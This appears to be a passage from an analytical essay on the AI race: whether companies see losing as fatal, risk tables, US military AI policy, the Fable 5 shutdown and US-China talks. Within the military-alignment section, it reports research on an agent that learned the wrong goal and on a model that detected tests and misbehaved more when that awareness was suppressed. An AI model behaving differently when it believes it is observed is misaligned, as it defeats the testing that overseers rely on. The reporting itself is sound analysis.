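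Small groups should make some of the decisions, because Levy's objection about individuals would otherwise apply here too. The researchers could assign head starts at random to test whether falling behind causes people to take more risk. They could also repeat the experiment with government officials and company executives, since members of the public may only be guessing how such people would behave.

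## Whether AI companies see losing the market as fatal

An AI company that loses the race could end up with a smaller share of the market, go bankrupt, or face a rival with a decisive advantage over everyone. Only the last outcome resembles the military defeat that states fear, because nobody could escape a rival able to overpower governments.

| What the company fears | Effect on the company | Effect on its leaders | Can it recover? |
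|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller share | Lower profits | They stay, or leave rich | Yes, with a better model |
| Bankruptcy | Creditors divide its assets | They lose their shares but can work elsewhere | Rarely, though its staff can start again |
| A rival's decisive advantage | It survives only if the rival allows it | They live under the rival's power, like everyone else | No |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that losing a race to AGI "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI does not provide a decisive advantage, because the losers could resist together and might catch up. They are discussing nations, but the point applies at least as well to companies, which the law protects from one another. AI companies therefore resemble threatened states only if their leaders expect the race to have a single permanent winner.

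### How often the lead has changed

The lead in AI has kept changing so far, whereas we would expect the company in front to pull away if the market were heading towards a single winner. OpenAI once looked unbeatable, Google seemed to pass it in late 2025, and by May 2026 many people thought Anthropic had surged ahead, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). Executives at all three companies increasingly called the race neck and neck. Google's return is especially good evidence that a company can catch up, because analysts and even its own former chief executive had described it as behind for much of the previous three years, according to Bergen and Purnell (2025) in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*.

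The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score for each model. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the top score alternated between models from OpenAI and Google.

| Release | New top model | Company | Score | Margin over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
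| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |

Google's margin in February is measured against another OpenAI model, which was released two weeks earlier and scored 155.9. The best score rose by about 1.1 points a month over this period, so three of the four new leaders were ahead by no more than a month's progress. Each score also has an uncertainty range of ten points or more, so even the order of the models is doubtful.

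Open models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, shows that the gap has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months since open models began to compete.

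These figures depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number does not show which abilities they lack. A company could also gain a decisive advantage from one ability, such as breaking into computers, even if its rivals kept up in everything else. Public comparisons can also miss the most capable systems, because companies do not release everything at once. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic was still letting only a select group use its Mythos model, according to Fortune (2026).

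Investors' valuations are harder to interpret than the changes of leader. In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI, which was by then trying to catch up, had been heading towards a valuation of $852 billion in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investors might value the runner-up at 88% as much as the leader because they think a company can do well in second place, or because they expect one company to take everything and have no idea which.

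### Why a single winner might still emerge

The past few years may be a poor guide if AI takes over most AI research, because a lead that hardly matters today could become decisive without getting any longer. If a rival follows the same path as the leader four months behind, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.3 times as capable as the rival. If AI-driven research speeds this up to a doubling every month, the same four months make the leader 16 times as capable.

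In an early 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave two reasons to doubt that losing the market would be fatal. One is diminishing returns. A company that devoted 70% of its computing power to training instead of 50% would have 1.4 times as much for training, but its model would be only slightly better. The other is that if AI can build AI, that ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a lasting edge. Amodei thought this would happen well after AI became as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", so the leader might have some time to use its advantage before others caught up.

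The cost of training keeps most companies out of the race. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than $630 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But several companies can afford these costs, and high costs tend to leave an industry with a few companies. Amodei compared AI to cloud computing, where he counts "three, maybe four" major providers. An investor with $100 billion has little reason to enter such a market, because another competitor would reduce the profits that made it attractive. He contrasted this with Facebook, which became dominant because people wanted to use the network their friends used. A chatbot is useful even if your friends use a different one.

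Cheaper imitation also limits how much a leader can gain. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models of a year earlier. Customers who don't need the newest abilities can therefore wait and pay much less, although a drug company looking for a new molecule may be willing to pay for the best model.

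Advanced chips are scarce enough that Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, described himself and Elon Musk "begging" Nvidia's chief executive to sell them more, according to the BBC. A company that bought most of the supply could starve its rivals. In practice, the rivals sell one another computing power. Anthropic has signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and more from SpaceX, which merged with Musk's xAI in February 2026. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026.)

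Google and Musk would be foolish to sell Anthropic this much computing power if they believed its victory would put them permanently at its mercy. Google, as an investor in Anthropic, also gains if Anthropic does well. The sales make more sense if Google and Musk expect several companies to prosper, though they may simply think the money will help them win. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This shortage makes it harder for any one company to serve the whole market, so customers whom the leader cannot supply have to go elsewhere.

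Skilled researchers are scarce too, but they take their knowledge with them when they move, so a company can pay for a strong team and lose it within weeks. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

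User data seems to help AI companies, and it could let a leader improve its products and attract still more users, but it has not been enough to protect a lead. Amodei describes something like this feedback loop at Anthropic, whose engineers use its programming tool, Claude Code, every day and report problems quickly. The tool now has millions of outside users as well. But OpenAI had far more public recognition when Anthropic caught up with it, and Google's vast stores of data did not keep it ahead after ChatGPT appeared.

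Large businesses are slow to adopt AI because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it. The same approvals make it inconvenient to change suppliers, and Amodei considers business customers less fickle than consumers. But all three of the largest cloud platforms offer Claude, so a company can try it without finding a new cloud provider. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, which would have been difficult if OpenAI's early lead in customers had closed the market to competitors. This growth doesn't measure how often customers switch, however, because many of Anthropic's customers may have been buying AI for the first time, and a business can pay for several models at once.

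### What company leaders have said about losing

A document Anthropic prepared for investors in 2023 contains the clearest statement that the race could have a permanent winner. Anthropic wrote that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years, and planned to spend $1 billion of it within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as any then available. A company asking for that much money has a reason to suggest that investors will not get another chance. Anthropic may also have meant only that newcomers would be unable to catch up, not established rivals such as OpenAI.

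The prediction looks doubtful now that several companies have produced similar models in 2025 and 2026, but it was about later years and could still come true. Amodei seems to have moved away from it. He told Patel that he expected three or four companies to share the market and didn't think it would become a monopoly.

Other leaders have said that they would rather spend too much on AI than too little. Sundar Pichai told investors in 2024 that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting (Sherwood News), and that failing to be in front had "a much more significant downside" (NZ Herald). In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that being late would be worse (Lazarus, 2025, *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He gave the example of a company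 that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three.

Pichai and Zuckerberg were comparing wasted money with missed profits. An executive who would gamble $200 billion of a rich company's money might refuse to gamble with people's lives, so these remarks are weak evidence of how much risk of a catastrophe either man would accept to avoid being late.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is said to have gone further. The investor Gavin Baker says Page has told employees, "I am willing to go bankrupt rather than lose this race", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler AI Race* (2026). If Page meant it literally, he considers losing worse than bankruptcy. But the remark is second-hand, and it would be a natural exaggeration for someone trying to motivate his staff. It is also easy for him to say, since his fortune passed $300 billion in July 2026, according to Fortune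 (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is far from running out of money.

Baker also says that the people who control the largest technology companies believe they are in a race to create a "Digital God" that could be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. Big Think agrees with him that these leaders will keep spending until there is irrefutable evidence that larger models no longer bring large improvements, and describes the race as existential for their "continued dominance". A company that loses its dominance may still survive as a business, as IBM did. In July 2026, Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway invested in Alphabet, said that some technology companies were playing a game they didn't want to play, and that IBM would have been happy to keep playing the one it dominated until the 1960s.

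Zuckerberg has come closer to describing a decisive advantage. In August 2026 he said he was more worried about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others discussed, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In an essay published the same day, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026), he argued that people should distribute superintelligence widely instead of leaving it to a few powerful institutions. Losing customers would not explain this fear of living under someone else's power. But he also opposed any policy that delayed American models by even a month, arguing that technological leads can last only weeks. If leads are that short, a company that loses first place should soon be able to regain it, unless something irreversible happens in the meantime.

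### Companies with and without other profits

Meta and Alphabet could survive losing the AI race in a way that OpenAI and Anthropic could not. Zuckerberg has acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic must keep raising money and could suffer from economic changes they don't control. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly thought the market for some start-ups without visible products was overheated but did not say the same of the biggest companies, according to UnHerd.

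Alphabet's results show how well a diversified company can do while it appears to be behind. In July 2026, analysts asked Pichai why the next Gemini model was late and whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* reports that he conceded Google was behind in programming. Yet Alphabet's revenue rose 24% in the second quarter and its cloud revenue rose 82%, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Some of the cloud growth came from selling computing power and AI services, so Google can make money from the boom even when another company has the best model. When Axios asked leading AI executives which American rival they feared most, they all named Google, partly because of its other large sources of income (*Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens*, 2025).

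A company that sells only AI has much less protection. Amodei explained its finances with simplified numbers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run for customers. The model makes a profit of $2 billion. But if the company also spends $10 billion in that second year on training a successor, it spends $7 billion more than it takes in that year. It needs investors to cover the difference, and they will do so only if they expect the next model to sell.

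Trout argues that this makes falling behind the most obvious threat to a start-up's survival. A company that misses its growth targets can lose its investors and have to close or sell itself to more aggressive owners. Its managers may worry about this far more than about a catastrophe, which seems unlikely in any given year. Fear of bankruptcy could therefore lead a start-up to neglect safety even if nobody there expected a rival to dominate the world.

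Racing can also bankrupt a company. Anthropic must order computing power a year or two before it knows how much customers will buy. At the start of 2026 its annualized revenue was about $10 billion, after growing tenfold in each of the previous years. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, and Amodei considered what would happen if the company ordered enough computing power to match that growth.

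| Growth in each of the two years | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly bill for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Amodei said that if the company bought $1 trillion of computing power, "there's no hedge on earth" that could keep it from going bankrupt, even with revenue of $800 billion. When Patel suggested that a competitor might buy that much, Amodei replied that the competitor would gain something but might destroy itself first. He also suspected that some other companies had not worked out the risks they were taking.

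Amodei's caution shows that wanting to win can be a reason to go more slowly, since a bankrupt company cannot win the race. It doesn't show that he would be content to lose. Fear of bankruptcy limits how much computing power a company buys, but gives it little reason to spend longer testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Testing costs money and delays sales, so a company worried about running out of cash might order fewer chips and cut back on safety too.

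The executives who have spoken most boldly about the consequences of losing the market run the companies best protected against them. If fear for a company's survival made its leaders reckless, we would expect the opposite. The difference probably reflects how large a loss each company could survive, since a mistake that would destroy Anthropic would be painful but survivable for Meta.

### If the belief in a single winner is false

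A leader who wrongly believes that the winner will take everything may accept as much risk as one who is right. Trout makes this point about AGI, arguing that whether it would really decide humanity's fate hardly matters for predicting how companies will behave, because their leaders appear to believe it would. He works for a company that insures AI, and he argues that the law should require such insurance. He therefore has some interest in showing that the industry neglects catastrophes, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his motives.

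The leader need not be certain whether the market will have a single permanent winner, either. In the earlier threshold example, racing raises the chance of winning from 30% to 60%, victory is worth 100 and catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose losing is worth 0 if there is a single winner and 80 if several companies share the market. If the leader gives a single winner a probability of q, losing is worth 80 × (1 − q) on average.

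| Chance the leader gives to a single winner | Average value of losing | Highest risk of catastrophe accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 6.5% |
| 25% | 60 | 14% |
| 50% | 40 | 24% |
| 75% | 20 | 35% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

A leader who sees a one in four chance that the market will have a single winner accepts more than twice as much risk of catastrophe as one who rules this out. Suppose racing carries a 12% risk of catastrophe and the market will in fact have room for several companies. The first leader races, because racing seems to be worth about 74 and holding back 72. The true values are 81 and 86, so racing is the worse choice even by the leader's own standards, before counting harm to others.

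Evidence about the market could therefore make companies more careful, as long as their leaders believe it. Frequent changes in which company is ahead and small gaps between models should reduce q. But someone who expects self-improving AI to change everything can accept all of this evidence, still think the decisive moment is a year or two away, and be hard to persuade otherwise until that moment has passed.

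### What a company's leader stands to lose

A company and its leader can lose very different amounts. If Alphabet's shares fell by 90%, Page would still have about $30 billion. The leader of a failed start-up would lose more of their wealth, but could probably raise money for another company or take a senior job at a competitor. The support Altman received in 2023 suggests that a well-known chief executive may even be able to take much of the staff with them.

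For most of these leaders, losing the race is therefore worth much closer to 80 than to 0 in purely personal terms. If losing is worth 80 and rivals pose no danger, even an entirely selfish leader should refuse a risk of catastrophe above 6.5%, well below the 25% that Amodei has given for AI as a whole.

A selfish leader could still go ahead if rivals were going to create most of the danger anyway, as in the earlier example where the same person accepted a total risk of about 25%. Pride may also matter, since someone who has spent years trying to build AGI first might find second place unbearable even if they kept their money. But fear of personal ruin poorly explains why these leaders race, because few of them face it.

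### When the stake is humanity's future

A common reply is that the founders don't care much about money. On this view, they believe AI will shape the whole future and want to make sure it goes well, so leaving with a few billion dollars would not make up for losing. To support this, Trout asks whether Altman and Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and he expects most readers to say no. Page's remark about bankruptcy also makes more sense if he wants something other than money.

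A company's sense of mission can also serve its interests. The blog post *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* argues that a market leader such as OpenAI wants to restrict AI to people who pay, while a company trailing it, such as Meta, wants to "empower everyone" because that would improve its position. The criticism is fair, but a company may still sincerely hold a belief that benefits it.

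Even if the founders mean what they say, caring about humanity doesn't obviously make someone more willing to race. A selfish person may regard human extinction as no worse than their own death, while a founder who cares about everyone alive and about later generations should consider it enormously worse. A founder's willingness to race also depends heavily on what they think a rival would do with the technology. If the goal is to cure diseases, for example, patients will benefit whichever company finds the cures.

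The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe a founder would accept, depending on how bad the founder considers a rival's victory and human extinction. It uses the same chances of winning as before and the same assumption that holding back carries no such risk.

| Value of a rival's victory | If extinction is worth 0 | If extinction is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the rival would misuse AI) | 50% | 2.8% |
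| 90 (the rival would use AI almost as well) | 3.1% | 0.3% |

A mission makes a founder willing to run a large risk only if a rival's victory seems almost as bad as extinction. That is hard to believe about competing American companies, whose staff move freely between them and whose leaders promise many of the same benefits. It is easier to believe about an authoritarian government, the rival Amodei mentions when explaining why democratic countries shouldn't stop. A founder might also fear that another company would be careless enough to cause the catastrophe. That founder should be willing to lose to a company that had shown it was more careful.

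## How governments have weighed speed against AI safety

In a strategy memo on 9 January 2026, US secretary of war Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He wrote that officials had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

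### What Hegseth meant by "alignment"

Hegseth did not define "alignment". To an AI researcher, he seems to be openly deciding to use AI that may not do what its makers intend. But in large organisations, the word often just means agreement between offices or policies, and in that sense he was only telling officials to act before everyone had agreed.

The rest of the memo somewhat supports the bureaucratic meaning. In the sentence before, Hegseth says he wants the department to manage cycle times and adoption rates, and in the sentence after, he orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly projects reach users. Neither sentence is about how an AI system behaves. Elsewhere he uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean agreement with the president's AI plan and with his own directives.

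However, the Chief Digital and AI Office also publishes a lexicon that defines alignment as a measure of whether AI models' behaviour and outputs represent human preferences or values. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu cite this definition in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They take Hegseth's sentence to be about the behaviour of AI. They are probably right, since "risks of imperfect alignment" would be an odd way to describe a disagreement between offices, but the memo doesn't confirm it.

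The memo makes unsafe AI more likely in either case. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use across the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them. He tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Congress has kept some control, because the defence act for 2026 requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, which the board cannot waive.

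Hegseth did not estimate the risk he was accepting or mention losing control of AI. The projects he listed range from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. If misaligned, such an agent could kill the wrong people and, in a crisis, help start a larger war. But most of the failures he could have had in mind are far smaller than a catastrophe. We therefore can't compare his memo with Dario Amodei's 25% estimate as if both men had accepted the same kind of danger.

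### What misalignment could do in a war

Withers and his co-authors think the department's urgency is appropriate, but they expect alignment to matter more as AI improves. They reviewed research on commercial models, which armed forces increasingly use, and worked out what it implies for war, but they did not test any military systems.

Faulty software has already killed soldiers. In 1991 a timing error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, and the missile killed 28 Americans. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace such faults through the code, but they can't do this with a large AI model. Making a misaligned system more capable may also make it more dangerous, because a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things will find more of them as it improves.

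Testing can fail to reveal that an AI system has learned the wrong goal. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. Until then, nobody could have told from its behaviour that it hadn't learned to seek the coin. Withers and his co-authors suggest that a military system could similarly learn to win battles without regard for whether winning them would escalate a war.

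Some models also detect that they are being tested. In certain tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. A department with 30 days to check a new model could easily assume from good test results that the model behaves well in general.

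War may make misalignment more likely to appear, because enemies try to deceive AI systems and battles produce situations unlike those in training. Developers have also mostly trained commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need systems that will deceive or help to kill when the right person authorises it. These expectations are sensible but have little direct evidence to support them. Withers and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have barely studied whether military settings make models misbehave more, and that by March 2026 the worst behaviour had appeared in experiments, not in actual use.

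They also question whether the military has to choose between speed and safety, since the advantage will go to whoever has reliable AI. An army gains nothing by fielding a targeting system six months early if its officers switch it off after it fires on their own troops. A threatened state therefore has a selfish reason to care about alignment, which people who argue that frightened states will gamble tend to overlook.

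Military self-interest protects better against ordinary accidents than against the loss of human control. Armed forces have the strongest reason to prevent failures that happen often and hurt their own side. A commander will soon find out about a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles, but he has a battle to win and may never see a flaw that stays hidden until AI systems are powerful enough to resist correction.

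### Trump's memorandum and the Navy's strategy

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set out an AI policy for all the national security agencies. He told them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". He also required every AI system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and did not repeat Hegseth's trade-off. The memorandum defines a steerable system as one whose internal behaviour people can shape so that it pursues the objectives they give it, and a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. These definitions are close to what AI researchers mean by alignment and control.

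It is harder to tell from the deadlines which requirement comes first. Agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so that they could take on new models quickly. Officials had the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which then needed a review. The memorandum does not require agencies to wait for these methods before they buy the models.

Another clause could make AI harder to stop. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter a system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off their equipment during a battle. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would need the government's approval to shut the system down.

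Specialists disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the responsible parts (both in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of removing guardrails.

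The Navy has since adopted Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, acting Navy secretary Hung Cao signed a strategy that includes this view as part of a "Wartime Approach". The Navy wants to run language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine units, even when an enemy has cut their communications. It will judge its progress mainly by how quickly it turns new data into a military response. Officers who have to respond faster will be tempted to shorten human checks.

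The push for speed has already brought AI into wide use. The department's main AI platform had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. The Decoder also reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Many of the uses are routine office work, so the growth doesn't measure how much dangerous AI the armed forces have accepted. But time savings that large help explain why officials see delay as harmful.

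### Trump's reply to calls for a slower pace

On 13 September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for AI development to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen".

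Over the next day he went further, calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen" (Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On social media, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

Hegseth acknowledged that imperfect alignment carries a risk but judged delay to be worse. Trump denied that the danger exists, so we can't tell from his words how much danger he would accept, just as we can't from Douglas Dillon's about Cuba. Suppose one president would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 6.5% in order to race and believes the risk is 0.1%, while another would accept up to 50% and believes it is 10%. Both would race, but if new evidence persuaded them that the risk was 20%, only the first would stop. Trump could be like either president, and we won't know which unless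 he comes to believe in the danger.

A president who thinks that the winner of the AI race wins everything has a strong motive to dismiss reasons for slowing down, but Trump questioned the executives' motives, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them into bankruptcy. His former AI adviser David Sacks was also hostile, but he did not rule out the danger. He told companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support their decision to slow down, and that they didn't need anyone's permission. This leaves the decision with the companies, which is strange for a government that considers AI decisive for national power.

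An accident or a convincing experiment could still lead a sceptical president to act quickly, as the same administration had already done in June over a danger it believed in.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. Fable had extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this on 11 June.

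The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). When Anthropic didn't, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

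The government worried that people would misuse Fable, not that the model would pursue its own aims. The seriousness of the problem is still disputed. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found they could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the problem seriously. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

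Officials may have had other motives. Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos abroad, and the administration suspected that one new recipient, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied any connection.

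In either case, the government restricted one of the country's best AI models within about a day of learning about a problem, based on evidence that many specialists found weak. Critics warned at the time that this would help China. A government willing to accept any risk for speed would not have done this. The episode fits better with a government that takes the risk of cyberattacks seriously but does not believe in runaway AI.

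The order also fits with rivalry. Taken literally, it would have let Americans keep using a model whose safeguards officials considered inadequate, while cutting off citizens of every other country, including allies. The choice of law partly explains this, because the United States had no AI safety law and Garekar notes that the White House had to use export controls. A week earlier, Trump had told the national security agencies to obtain the most advanced models without delay. The two decisions are consistent if the aim was to give American forces the strongest AI and keep it from everyone else. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, drew that conclusion and accused Washington of wanting an "absolute monopoly".

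Anthropic got Fable back after making changes and promises. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an additional filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often, and it promised the government early access to test its most capable models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Lutnick used the word in neither its technical nor its bureaucratic sense, which is a reason not to read too much into Hegseth's use of it.

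The order has also affected other companies. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a supposedly voluntary system for vetting new models (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). In practice, the government has become more willing to delay AI than Trump's remarks in September suggest. But the test the official described measures how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, so a misaligned model with modest hacking skills could pass it.

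### China's conduct and the talks with Trump

China's government also rejected the calls for a slower pace. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper efforts to govern AI, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Some people in China saw the proposal as an attempt to protect the American lead, like the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Refusing to slow down while behind is compatible with wanting to discuss safety, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Forlini that President Xi Jinping wanted a "serious dialogue" about the safety of frontier models.

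Trump and Xi made some progress that autumn. After they met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

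These agreements would not slow either country much. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision but can't do much to check it. Nothing the two governments announced limits how quickly they build more capable AI. The incident channel could still be valuable because it gives each side a way to explain that a malfunction is not an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American missile test or a lost pilot could have been mistaken for the start of a war.

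Trump's talk of guardrails in November is hard to reconcile with his claim in September that the dangers won't happen. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of terrorists and criminals, since one analyst expected the two leaders to discuss, among other subjects, how to prevent them from using AI against banks or power grids.

China is also adopting military AI quickly. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of its army's procurement requests and found that it was testing AI for operating uncrewed combat vehicles, finding targets and spreading deepfakes. These requests show what the army wants to buy, but not how carefully it will test the systems. In NSPM-11, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He gives no evidence for this, and a government that wants to adopt military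 AI faster has a reason to believe it.

At home, China imposed binding rules on AI earlier than the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and require a security assessment for AI services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so they do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory. China has therefore been willing to slow its companies down over political speech, which its leaders certainly see as a danger, just as the United States was willing to slow its companies down over hacking.

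### What peacetime rivalry can tell us

Neither government has yet acted as though it feared imminent defeat by AI. Hegseth wrote of building on America's lead, and Trump said the country was ahead. Kennedy, too, accepted a large risk without expecting to lose a war. If American officials are willing to cut testing when they think they are winning, they might cut more if they thought they were losing.

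Their plans for war also favor speed. Hegseth told officials to handle risk "as if we were at war" because he assumed that war justifies taking more of it. The Navy's strategy would create an "AI War Council" to approve in advance how the rules on data, secrecy and the use of AI will change in wartime. The council is meant to speed up decisions, and officers who have these approvals will need to argue much less before using a system they haven't fully tested.

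But accepting a risk on paper is easy in peacetime, when a failure may only waste money or cause embarrassment. In a war, commanders could lose a battle because an AI system misinterpreted its orders, so they may become more careful about the failures they can see. The theory of threat rigidity predicts that they would fall back on familiar weapons. But if they believed every familiar weapon had failed, fear might push them towards AI they don't trust.

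The United States has already used AI in a war. Its forces reportedly used Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes against Iran. This shows that a military will rely on a commercial model when lives are at stake. But Iran could not have conquered the United States, and a mistake would have mostly endangered Iranians.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is better evidence of how safe American leaders feel. In his memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American business. A government that expected to lose a war within months would probably have accepted the two restrictions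 to keep using one of the world's best AI models.

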